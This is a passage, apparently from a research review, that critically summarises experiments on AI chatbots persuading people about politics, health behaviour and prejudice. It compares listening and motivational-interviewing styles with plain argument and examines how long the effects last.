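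Some of the apparent benefit of good listening could also come from the comparison with inattentive listeners, since it is mildly insulting when someone drifts off while you defend your opinion. In the vaccination-card experiment, people with a good listener did become less extreme than they had been beforehand, so the insult can't explain the whole effect. But they had also just spent ten minutes with a pleasant person who disagreed with them, and some may have softened their final rating out of politeness.

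### A chatbot that listens while it argues

The closest AI counterpart is a pair of experiments with 1,035 American adults in January and February 2025, reported in Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then wrote at least three sentences defending the view they held most strongly. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, then argued against that view. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

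The researchers varied the chatbot's manner but kept its task the same. A blunt version presented its counterarguments firmly and avoided phrases that signalled openness. A listening version acknowledged what the participant had said, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

Both versions made people's opinions less extreme than the firefighter chat did, by almost the same amount (*d* = 0.27 for the listening version and 0.28 for the blunt one). The interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.20, so a modest advantage for listening is possible. The manipulation was strong. When Hruschka and Appel asked participants in the second experiment how well the AI had listened, ratings of the two versions differed by 3.5 standard deviations.

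These figures also measure distance from the middle of a scale, but they are easier to interpret than the Israeli ones. The chatbot always opposed the participant, so moving towards the middle meant moving towards the chatbot's side. The measure understates changes of mind large enough to cross the middle. Someone who went from 5 points on one side to 3 points on the other moved by 8 points but counts as only 2 points less extreme.

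Hruschka and Appel needed the firefighter group as a control because they chose the issue on which each person had given their most extreme answer. People selected for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Without the control group, the researchers would have mistaken some of that change for persuasion.

The chatbot's manner did affect how people felt about humans who disagreed with them on the issue. People who talked with the listening version became warmer towards these opponents. Their ratings on a feeling thermometer improved by 0.55 standard deviations more than those of people who talked with the blunt version, but by only 0.23 more than those of the firefighter group. More than half of the larger gap therefore seems to come from the blunt chatbot making people colder. When participants rated their opponents on traits such as selfishness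 and intelligence, the listening group's ratings were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than those of either other group, with no sign that the blunt version had made ratings worse.

Listening also made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong (*d* = 0.26), and people who admitted this tended to become less extreme, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Multiplying the two gives an expected effect on opinions of about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. An effect of that size is roughly what we would expect if listening helps persuasion a little.

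Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the chat, so nobody knows whether the warmth lasted. They also did not vary whether the chatbot told a story. The human experiments suggest that an AI should look for a good story. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were no more persuasive when instructed to tell stories, but many of the issues they discussed, such as high-speed rail, had little to do with how people feel about a group.

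Of all the attitudes Hruschka and Appel measured, people's willingness to talk to the same chatbot again differed most. It was 1.35 standard deviations higher after the listening version than after the blunt one. People who had used the listening version were also somewhat more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them (*d* = 0.29). An AI that people return to has more chances to tell them a story or make an argument, so listening could increase persuasion over many conversations even if it adds almost nothing to a single one. All of these experiments measured only the effect of a single conversation.

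## Do people persuade themselves when an AI asks the questions?

In Santoro and colleagues' video conversations, good listening did little to make a canvasser's story more convincing. In motivational interviewing (MI), the practitioner listens to draw out the client's own reasons for change. If people are persuaded by their own reasons, an AI needs only good questions and some sense of which answers to follow up, without a moving story or a stock of facts.

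### From a question to a decision

Motivational interviewing (MI) suits people who are ambivalent, meaning they see reasons both to change and to stay as they are. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, put more than half of all smokers in this group. These smokers know that smoking harms them, but they enjoy it and spend little time thinking about stopping.

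Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the counsellor's four tasks in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. Engaging means building rapport, and focusing means settling what to talk about. Evoking means bringing out both sides of the client's ambivalence and then strengthening the side that favours change. The fourth task, planning, begins only after evoking.

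Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change*, list four techniques that counsellors use. Open questions invite more than a yes or no. Affirmations recognise the client's strengths, which builds confidence. Simple reflections restate what the client has said in different words, while complex ones link it to something else in the client's life. Summaries pull the main points together.

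Suppose a smoker says that the cigarette after dinner is their only quiet ten minutes of the day. If a counsellor replied that smoking shortens lives, the smoker would probably argue back, perhaps by mentioning a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. A counsellor using motivational interviewing (MI) might instead say that it must be good to have ten minutes when nobody wants anything. The smoker agrees, and adds that lately they have been smoking behind the garage so their daughter doesn't see. The counsellor says, "You'd rather she didn't see you smoking." The smoker replies that she is eight and copies everything they do, and that they would hate it if she started.

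The smoker has now given a reason to quit and is unlikely to argue with it. The remark about the daughter is change talk, while the one about the quiet ten minutes is sustain talk, a reason to keep smoking. The counsellor supplied no facts but steered the conversation by following up on the first remark and not the second. Someone who reflected everything equally would have heard as much about the pleasures of smoking as about reasons to quit.

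Change talk can be weaker or stronger. Zhu and colleagues distinguish statements of desire, ability, reason or need, which prepare for a change, from statements that the client will act, is getting ready to act or has already taken a step. "I'd hate it if she started" is an example of the first, weaker kind, while "I'll leave the packet at work on Friday" is a commitment. Counsellors try to hear plenty of the weaker kind before asking for a plan, because a client who is still undecided may respond to pressure by defending the habit.

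In motivational interviewing (MI) theory, the counsellor's questions elicit change talk, which leads to commitment and then to changes in behaviour. An AI could elicit change talk without producing commitment or changes in behaviour.

### How much human counsellors achieve

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* presents a 2023 review by Schwenker and colleagues, who pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Counsellors saw people face to face for one to nine sessions. In the table of standardised effects, positive numbers mean the motivational interviewing group drank less or used fewer drugs, and an asterisk marks an effect whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

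| MI compared with | Right after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | – | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

How effective MI looks depends largely on what it is compared with. It does better than no treatment, at least for a while. Its results differ little from those of usual treatment, such as advice to stop and some educational material, and the trials detected no difference between MI and other active treatments.

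Fading probably explains some of the fall from 0.48 to 0.12 in the top row, but the trials differ between time points, and the 0.48 comes from only 471 people, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.89. In the review's 2011 version, *Motivational interviewing for substance abuse*, the immediate effect was 0.79, while the short-term and medium-term effects were 0.17 and 0.15, close to the later figures. The immediate effect is the largest and the least stable, so AI studies that measure only that effect call for caution.

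Schwenker and colleagues rate their confidence in the evidence as moderate at best, and judge 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. The firmest result is that MI worked better than assessment and feedback, in which people received relevant reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling, so conversation seems to add something to written information. Information may also add something to conversation. *Day-Level Mediators of Change in Brief Motivational Intervention for Alcohol Use* (2026) cites trials in which MI combined with personal feedback, such as how a person's drinking compares with other people's, worked better than either alone.

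MI is supposed to work by strengthening motivation, yet people who received it were no readier to change than people who received no treatment (0.05, interval −0.11 to 0.22). The certainty of this result is very low, and a short questionnaire may be a poor measure of motivation. Still, MI may reduce drinking in some other way, for instance because people find their drinking harder to ignore after discussing it for an hour.

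### Whether the client's own words do the work

Ali and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Apodaca and Longabaugh, which found that a higher share of change talk was associated with better outcomes. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a moderately strong correlation between therapists' empathy and their clients' outcomes.

Neither correlation shows what causes what. A smoker who has half decided to quit will talk more about quitting and be more likely to quit, even if the talking does nothing. Clients who are making progress may also be easier to empathise with.

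Older experiments on self-persuasion come closer to a causal test. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a short talk in favour of an opinion while other students listened. On most topics, the speakers' opinions shifted more than the listeners'. In a later experiment, students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read a script aloud, which suggests that finding one's own words matters.

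But the speakers in those experiments could not choose which side to argue. When an MI counsellor asks an open question about smoking, the smoker may defend it, and if people believe what they hear themselves say, that defence should persuade the smoker too. A skilled counsellor therefore draws out more arguments for quitting than for smoking.

### Writing the counsellor's lines

Language models can produce sentences that sound like motivational interviewing. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with an addiction psychiatrist in South India. Given transcripts of counselling sessions, the models wrote the counsellor's next line at every turn. Two raters scored the results with a standard coding manual, without knowing who had written what.

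On 34 real sessions with patients, the three best models outscored the psychiatrist. About 96 percent of their reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of hers, and they offered at least 2.8 reflections per question, while she offered 1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the sessions. The psychiatrist did much better on a separate set of written dialogues, where she had time to polish her responses. Two other psychiatrists did little better than chance at identifying which versions of those dialogues came from an AI.

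But whatever a model wrote, the patient's next reply was the one really given to the psychiatrist, so the test measures how well the models write lines, not how patients would respond to them. The psychiatrist's typical line was 7 words long, while the models' ranged from 27 to 46. That difference may matter, because a rich reflection earns credit under the manual, but a patient may say more in reply to "And then what happened?"

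### A chatbot for smokers

Ali and colleagues tested the next step with real smokers. They built their counsellor, MIBot, on GPT-4o and improved its instructions with clinicians who practise MI. The clinicians complained that early versions talked too much, made assumptions about how heavily the person smoked, brought up smoking before building any rapport, and could start planning too soon.

The researchers then recruited 106 people online who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, nearly all of whom doubted they could quit. The conversational part took about 19 minutes. Participants rated three things from 0 to 10 before it, immediately afterwards and a week later.

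| Average rating | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The researchers had chosen confidence as their main measure because it predicts quitting best. After a week, it had risen by 1.7 points. About 60 percent of participants had become more confident, and 14 percent had become less confident. The rise in importance was small but statistically significant, and the rise in readiness could be due to chance. For comparison, Ali and colleagues cite a study in which human counsellors raised confidence by 2.5 points over five sessions.

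An automated grader, also built on GPT-4o, classed 98 percent of the chatbot's statements as consistent with MI, compared with 92 percent in a collection of good human demonstrations. The grader's labels matched those of four human annotators fairly well on ten of the transcripts. It was slightly lenient because it counted every question as consistent with MI, whereas only open questions count under the standard manual. More important for the theory, 59 percent of the smokers' statements for or against changing were in favor of it (change talk), compared with 53 percent in the good demonstrations and 23 percent in a set of poor ones.

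So a chatbot can follow the method closely, and smokers who talk with it produce plenty of change talk. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the conversation caused the rise in confidence. The researchers had screened out most people with high confidence, so some of the change would probably have happened anyway, as with the extreme opinions that Hruschka and Appel selected. Confidence, the rating used for selection, rose by far the most of the three ratings, as expected if selection explains part of the rise, but it also had the most room to rise.

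The pattern is also a little odd if people were persuading themselves. A smoker who has just talked about a daughter copying them should think quitting matters more, but ratings of its importance rose by only about half a point. Affirmations could have made people feel more capable of quitting without giving them a new reason to do it.

Bak and colleagues' counselling chatbot for people ambivalent about healthy eating produced results closer to the theory. Participants' intentions to change their diet rose immediately after they talked with it, while their knowledge and perceptions did not change. This would be expected if people were supplying their own reasons, but they could also have been giving the answers they thought a supportive counsellor would want.

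### Trials with a comparison group

Few studies can separate these explanations. *New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver MI, found 15 eligible studies, three of them randomised. Two of those three compared an MI chatbot with a confrontational one, so they don't show whether MI works better than a good leaflet.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. In May and June 2025 they recruited Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer, and analysed the answers of 915. One group chatted with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to use motivational interviewing (MI). A second read a single persuasive message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their age, sex, education and politics. A third read a patient leaflet from a medical journal,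 and a control group read an unrelated story about a cat and a dog. Everyone spent at least three minutes on the task, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a screening test within a year.

| Compared with the story | Rise in intention to take a stool test | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| MI chatbot | 13.8 points | 0.64 |
| Single AI message | 12.9 points | 0.60 |
| Expert leaflet | 7.5 points | 0.35 |

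For the stool test, the chatbot beat the leaflet but not the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. For colonoscopy, a more unpleasant test that people know more about, neither AI version beat the leaflet. Sehgal and colleagues rightly do not call the chatbot and the message equally good, because their trial could not rule out an advantage of almost 5 points for the chatbot on the stool test, or of more than 4 points for the message on colonoscopy.

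This is only weak evidence against self-persuasion, because the chatbot did not do MI well. It taught the participant something in 65 percent of its turns, made the participant's values explicit in about 4 percent, and asked for their perspective in about 1 percent. The average participant typed 88 words and received 1,226, about 14 for each word typed. In the real sessions that Jha and colleagues transcribed, patients typically said nearly two words for each word the psychiatrist said. Sehgal and colleagues' participants had little chance to persuade themselves. The result mostly shows that presenting a persuasive leaflet as a chat does not make it much more persuasive.

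The result is also about intentions rather than behavior. Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which about 80 percent of people who intended to have a bowel examination had one. But no chatbot had urged those people on a few seconds before they stated their intentions, so the same share may not apply here.

Trials that measure behaviour are smaller. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to one of two versions of an exercise app for four weeks. One version had a language-model coach that chose a motivational interviewing strategy before each reply. The other had the same goals, charts and reminders but no language model. Both groups became more active, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled. Data from the participants' wearable devices showed no advantage from the coach.

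The coach did affect what people thought. Those who used it believed more strongly that their activity was doing them good, enjoyed exercise more, and were kinder to themselves after missing a goal. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes may later help people keep a habit going, which is plausible, but four weeks is too short to tell.

The trial was also too small to answer the question. With 27 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. Human counsellors achieved an effect of 0.20 standard deviations over no treatment at short-term follow-up, and detecting that with the same probability would take about 390 people per group. Jörke and colleagues did not design the study to test effectiveness.

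Li and colleagues had 13 people use three versions of a GPT-4o exercise coach on WhatsApp over six weeks. The versions differed only in empathy, and all began with a motivational interviewing session. Participants had trouble telling the versions apart and often rated the unempathic one as more useful, yet their step counts rose more with the empathic ones. If this held up in a larger group, it would suggest that people are poor judges of what motivates them. But with only 13 people, a few busy weeks or bad weather could produce the same pattern.

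The most impressive change in behaviour comes from a trial that Sehgal and colleagues mention. Parents of schoolchildren had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, and three times as many children had an HPV vaccination or an appointment for one as in a group whose parents got nothing. The difference could be due to the chatbot answering parents' questions or simply reminding them about the vaccine. In another trial, a three-minute chat about the HPV vaccine did no better than a factsheet that took just as long to read.

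### Motivational interviewing about politics

These chatbots all promoted something that most participants already partly wanted. Politics is a harder test, but in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) expected MI to work there. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration (1,862 Americans) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). In each, the model argued against the participant's opinion in one of four ways. Control participants read or chatted about board games.

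Argyle and colleagues predicted this order, from least to most persuasive:

1. A single general message.
2. A single message tailored to the participant's background and politics.
3. A six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case.
4. A six-turn motivational interview.

They reasoned that people argue back when someone attacks an opinion they hold strongly, and that an interview avoids this by letting them find the reasons in their own experience. They instructed GPT-4 to help participants convince themselves and not to introduce new arguments.

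The treatments typically moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview was often the weakest and least consistent of the four treatments, and its effect on opinion about immigration was indistinguishable from zero. Effects on participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who held the promoted view followed a similar pattern.

The differences between the four treatments were mostly too small to be reliable, so we can't conclude that interviewing is worse than arguing. But the experiments could detect gaps of about 1.5 points, and an interview that worked as well as the theory predicts should have been ahead by more than that. Both kinds of conversation made people more respectful of their opponents in the classroom experiment, but not in the immigration experiment. The classroom result resembles what Hruschka and Appel found for a chatbot that listened.

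### Why the interview fell short

The most obvious explanation is that MI needs people to be ambivalent. A smoker who wants to quit but also wants a cigarette can readily offer change talk, such as reasons to quit. A person who firmly opposes more immigration may have none to offer, and an open question then gives them a chance to explain why they are right. If giving reasons persuades the person who gives them, this interview would have strengthened the opinion it was meant to weaken.

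Argyle and colleagues' results by subgroup offer a rough check on whether firm opinions were the problem. If they were, the interview should have done relatively well with the participants who started out neutral, about three in ten, and it did not clearly do so. But each interview group had only 86 to 100 neutral people, so a gap would have had to be around 3 points to show up. Neutral people are also not necessarily ambivalent, since someone who has never thought about the classroom rules has no reasons on either side for a counsellor to find.

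All four treatments tried to move participants away from their own views, and the three other than the interview worked, so this alone can't explain the ranking. It matters only if it hurts an interview more than an argument. It might, because an interview depends on the participant to come up with reasons, while an argument supplies them. Motivational interviewing also assumes that the client at least partly shares the goal, and here the researchers had chosen it.

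The lack of information is a better explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues' listening models also offered few facts and were the least persuasive. Sehgal and colleagues' chatbot, which did about as well as a written message, taught in most of its turns, whereas GPT-4 was instructed not to teach at all. The human trials that combined MI with personal feedback also support this explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the studies differ in topic, model and much else, but researchers could test the explanation cheaply by giving half of an interview's participants three relevant facts before the final question.

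Six turns are also very few. The psychiatrist in Jha and colleagues' study typically spoke more than 60 times in a session. Zhu and colleagues, who built a simulated smoker to test AI counsellors, allow ten client turns just to bring out one reason for change and one against, before the counsellor tries to strengthen the case for change. The direct conversation also had only six turns, but a model that argues can make its best point in its first message.

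Another possibility is that GPT-4 did not steer enough. Argyle and colleagues mapped the wording of the model's messages and found that interviews promoting a liberal position looked almost the same as those promoting a conservative one. Some similarity is expected from a model that adds no arguments. But an MI counsellor leads by choosing what to reflect, as with the smoker's daughter, and a model that reflected everything would change people's views little. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may be better at choosing what to reflect.

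None of these experiments isolates the effect MI depends on, that a reason is more persuasive when people come up with it themselves. To test this, researchers could randomly pair participants. An AI would interview one member of each pair about a policy and collect the reasons they gave for changing their mind, then present those reasons to the other member as its own arguments. If the people interviewed change no more than the people who read the reasons, the AI could save time by writing the reasons itself.

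## How long the effects last

Nearly all AI results so far come from questions answered within minutes of the conversation, but the case for deep canvassing depends on effects that last for months. Several teams have followed up with participants after a week or a month, and one did so after most of a year.

### Ten months after talking with an AI

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their contests between AI and human persuaders. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people, about two thirds of the participants, again rated the policies they had discussed. This was five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten.

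Among these people, the AI had moved opinion by 12.9 points relative to the control group. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders had moved opinion by 7.3 points, and 0.4 points remained (interval −1.1 to 1.9), a difference that chance could explain.

The AI therefore retained about 14 percent of its effect, and the humans 5 percent. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a rough range of 3 to 26 percent for the AI and −15 to 26 percent for the humans. These ranges overlap so much that we can't say the AI's effects fade more slowly. The AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

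Dropout is unlikely to explain that lead. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a person, and the lead remained after a worst-case correction like the one Crabtree and colleagues used. However, Hackenburg and colleagues had preregistered the experiments but not the follow-up.

The follow-up gives no sign that the AI did worse, though there was some reason to expect it to. Its long, fast replies may have left people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

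Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that disappeared may never have been real changes of opinion.

A lasting effect on behaviour was harder to detect. In the charity experiment, participants who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than those who talked with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, everyone received another £1 and decided again how much to give. The difference was now 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so anywhere from none to about a third of the original difference might have remained.

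The 1.9 points are more impressive compared with the canvassers' results. Four and a half months after the 2018 doorstep conversations about immigration, the effect on policy opinions was 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 points on the invented tram scale. An AI that argues from facts may therefore have about the same lasting effect as the canvassers, even if most of its large initial effect fades. But the canvassers' figure includes people who closed the door early, while the AI talked with paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation.

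### Kidney sales over eighteen weeks

A single follow-up can't show when an effect faded. For the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing* (University of Waterloo, 2025), Sheen asked people for their opinion right after a conversation and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later.

Sheen theorized that persuasion usually fades because people barely think about the message. The effects of a conversation should last longer because it makes people put their thoughts into words and respond to objections. The topic was whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. About 80 percent of economists support allowing this, compared with 44 percent of the public.

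The first experiment had 632 American participants. Most stated their view in a sentence and could then reply up to three times to GPT-3.5, which argued for legal sales in one of four ways: by appealing to the good of society, to individual rights or to emotion, or by telling a story. One story was about Leila, a woman in a mountain village who could not legally pay a traveller for a kidney. The exchange took about four minutes. The control group spent the same time writing a paragraph about their own views, and those views did not change.

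All four kinds of argument worked at first, and none clearly worked better than the others. Compared with the control group, people who talked with GPT-3.5 moved by 0.42 standard deviations immediately and 0.26 after a week. The differences of 0.14 at seven weeks and 0.13 at eighteen weeks were not statistically significant. The 0.13 seems slightly too low, since Sheen's test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.18.

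Sheen's summary is more optimistic, describing change that persisted for eighteen weeks and stories as the only kind of argument still effective at seven weeks. Both claims compare people's later answers with their own first answers. At eighteen weeks, scores among people who had talked with GPT-3.5 had risen from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale, which is unlikely to be chance. But the control group's scores had fallen from 3.61 to 3.57, and the difference between the two changes could easily be chance (p = .15).

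The claim about stories has the same problem. At seven weeks, the change was barely significant in the story group (p = .045) and narrowly missed significance in the group that heard about the good of society (p = .08). But the changes were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, and a direct comparison gave no sign that the groups differed.

Only 350 people answered at eighteen weeks, and the interval around the estimate of 0.18 runs from about −0.06 to 0.42. That range includes both zero and the full size of the immediate effect, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the effect had gone.

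In a second experiment, 867 people either wrote a paragraph or talked with GPT-4o about kidney sales or free trade. The model told those who talked with it either why their own party supported the policy or why the other party opposed it. The effect fell from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.13 in a week, so it lasted no better with the newer model.

Sheen also asked these people what they remembered. The vividness of their memory of the exchange correlated weakly with how much they had changed (r = 0.12), and being persuaded may make a conversation more memorable. How accurately they recalled the argument was essentially unrelated to how much they had changed (r = −0.01). People can presumably forget the facts and keep the conclusion they drew from them.

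Neither experiment tests the theory that taking part in a conversation makes an effect last. To test it, Sheen would have needed a group that read the same arguments without replying.

### The other follow-ups

Crabtree and colleagues surveyed their participants again a week after GPT-4o had argued for transgender rights. After adjusting for dropout, they found that none of the effects was statistically significant. The effect on agreement with statements about rights barely changed, from 0.088 standard deviations to 0.087, but it stopped being significant because fewer people answered, which made the estimate less precise. The effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7.

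Intentions to act fell furthest, from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04. This fits the suspicion that the chatbot's closing request had inflated them.

Lira Luttges and colleagues followed 1,104 Democrats for a week after a five-minute chat with either their simulated Republican or a control chatbot. By the end of the week, most of the added warmth toward Republicans was gone, and what remained was strongest among the most extreme partisans. The researchers had expected the warmth to fade, because people build up their feelings about the other party over years and the media probably reinforce them every day.

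The lasting effect of the AI deep canvass about undocumented immigrants is less clear. Costello and colleagues found that five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, the immigration group was still 2.56 points less prejudiced than the smartphone group on a scale from 0 to 100. The p-value of .005 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.3 points. The earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30 to 40 percent of the initial effects on both prejudice and policy support remained.

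These two results are hard to reconcile. In the earlier version, the immediate effect on prejudice was 0.13 standard deviations, and 40 percent of that is about 0.05. If 2.56 points equaled 0.05 standard deviations, the standard deviation would be about 50 points, which is possible only if half of the participants answer 0 and the other half 100. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 24 points, 2.56 points would be 0.11 standard deviations, or most of the immediate effect. Costello and colleagues presumably changed the measure or the analysis between versions.

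The newer abstract reports no five-week result for policy support. If the effect fell to 30 to 40 percent of its initial 0.15 standard deviations, about 0.05 would remain, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with 1,108 people. So the evidence that the effects of an AI deep canvass last five weeks is reasonably good for prejudice but not for policy support.

The effect of chatbots that argued for lower college fees lasted better. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, it fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks. The effect of the teacher's video fell by almost the same amount, from 0.349 to 0.196. How long this effect lasts doesn't seem to depend on having a conversation or on whether the source is a person.

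The table lists these results in order of delay. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95 percent intervals. For most rows, the calculation assumes that the errors in the two effects are independent, which probably makes those intervals a little too wide.

| Study | Persuader | Outcome | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | GPT-4o | Index of support for transgender rights | 1 week | 0.22 SD | 0.10 SD | 43% (−14 to 101) |
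| Sheen, second experiment | GPT-4o | Kidney sales or free trade | 1 week | 0.36 SD | 0.13 SD | 36% (−11 to 83) |
| Sheen, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | Kidney sales | 1 week | 0.42 SD | 0.26 SD | 62% (5 to 119) |
| | | | 7 weeks | 0.42 SD | 0.14 SD | 33% (−21 to 88) |
| | | | 18 weeks | 0.42 SD | 0.18 SD | 43% (−18 to 104) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, eight instructions | GPT-4o | UK policies | 1 month | About 10 pp | About 4 pp | 36% and 42% in two rounds |
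| Costello and colleagues | AI deep canvass | Prejudice towards undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 0.12 SD | 2.56 points | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Help with immigrants' college costs | 5 weeks | 0.363 points | 0.206 points | 57% (38 to 76) |
| | Teacher on video | Same | 5 weeks | 0.349 points | 0.196 points | 56% (33 to 80) |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | GPT-4 Turbo | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 20% lower | Still lower | – |
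| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with humans | Several AI models | UK policies | 10 months (median) | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% (3 to 26) |
| | Humans, by text | Same | 10 months (median) | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% (−15 to 26) |

Two experiments that are harder to compare with these found no fading over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people, some of whom had a conversation with an AI that prompted them to reflect. The conversation moderately increased intellectual humility, or acceptance that one's beliefs may be wrong (by 0.41 standard deviations), and 102 percent of that increase remained after two weeks. The interval for the change between the two surveys is consistent with any share from about 50 to 150 percent.

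This is the most encouraging evidence that the effects of reflection last. But participants were rating their own humility, and a change in humility doesn't have to withstand opposing campaigns, as a change in attitudes toward immigration does.

The other experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one in about 50 people. The difference between their effects was slightly larger two weeks later than immediately after the conversations. This is weak evidence that the effect lasted, because the sample was small and two outliers were removed.

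### A constant rate of fading does not fit

If the same fraction *s* of an effect survived each month, the share left after *t* months would be *s*^*t*, and a one-month follow-up would be enough to predict what happens after a year. The one-month result for GPT-4o implies that *s* is between 0.36 and 0.42.

At the higher figure, with 42 percent of the effect remaining after each month, about 0.02 percent (0.42^10) would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to 0.002 points, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points.

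The calculation also fails when it starts from the ten-month figure. If 14 percent of the effect survives for ten months, *s* is 0.14^(1/10), or 0.82, so 82 percent should have been left after one month. Even if the true ten-month share were only 3 percent, the bottom of its range, the one-month share should have been about 70 percent. Some people answered sooner than ten months, but that doesn't explain the mismatch, because if *s* were 0.42, little more than 1 percent would be left after five months.

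Much of the effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a smaller part fades very slowly. Sheen's first experiment roughly fits this pattern. The effect shrank by more than a third in the first week, but the estimates for seven and eighteen weeks are about the same. If 62 percent of the effect had survived each week, only about 3 percent would have been left by week seven, when Sheen measured 33 percent. The intervals around these estimates are too wide for this experiment alone to rule out a constant rate of decline.

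The slowly fading remainder could mean that everyone keeps a seventh of their initial change, or that one person in seven keeps all of it while the others go back to their old opinion. The average would be the same in both cases.

The calculation combines two studies that differ in more than the delay. The one-month result comes from GPT-4o, on issues the researchers chose and with a range of instructions. The ten-month result comes from several models, most of them newer, which always led with facts and discussed policies that debaters had picked as easy to argue. The conversations in the ten-month study may have kept 82 percent of their effect after a month, in which case a constant rate would fit them.

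To settle this, researchers would need to follow the participants in one set of conversations for a year. They could randomly choose which participants to contact after a week, a month, six months or a year, so that nobody answers the same question five times.

### Why retained shares are hard to compare

Asking the same question repeatedly can make an effect look more durable than it is. Someone who rated a policy at 70 after a chat may remember that number a week later and give it again to be consistent. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members would be repeating answers that no one had tried to change. Few people will remember a number for ten months, so this probably matters most in the shortest follow-ups.

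Participants' wish to please the researcher works in the opposite direction. If 4 of the AI's original 12.9 points were politeness, the real effect was 8.9 points, and 21 percent of it lasted, not 14 percent. Researchers whose participants were more eager to please would therefore report faster fading, even if the change in participants' opinions lasted just as long.

Dropout can also distort the share. In Crabtree and colleagues' study, 37 percent of the people assigned to talk with GPT-4o answered the survey a week later, compared with 43 percent of the control group. Under worst-case assumptions about who didn't answer, the effect on warmth could have been as low as −5.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating both figures from the same people.

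Crabtree and colleagues found a small effect on agreement with statements about rights. An estimated 99 percent of that effect remained at follow-up, but the interval runs from about −44 to 241 percent. The share that remained also depended on the outcome, with the same conversations keeping 43 percent of their effect on warmth and 19 percent of their effect on intentions. Comparing the persistence of an AI's effect on policy opinions with that of a canvasser's effect on prejudice could therefore be misleading even if everything else were equal.

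The biggest difference between the human and AI figures may be that the canvassers' effects were first measured days after the visit. In Kalla and Broockman's study, the canvassers' effect on views about immigration policy fell from 0.11 standard deviations in the first survey to 0.08 in the last, so 73 percent remained. If we ignore Sheen's immediate measurement and start at one week, GPT-3.5's effect on opinions about kidney sales fell from 0.26 to 0.18, so 69 percent remained. Sheen's figures are far too imprecise to show that the two effects fade equally, but they show how much of the canvassers' apparent advantage could come from a later first survey.

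### When a canvass did not last

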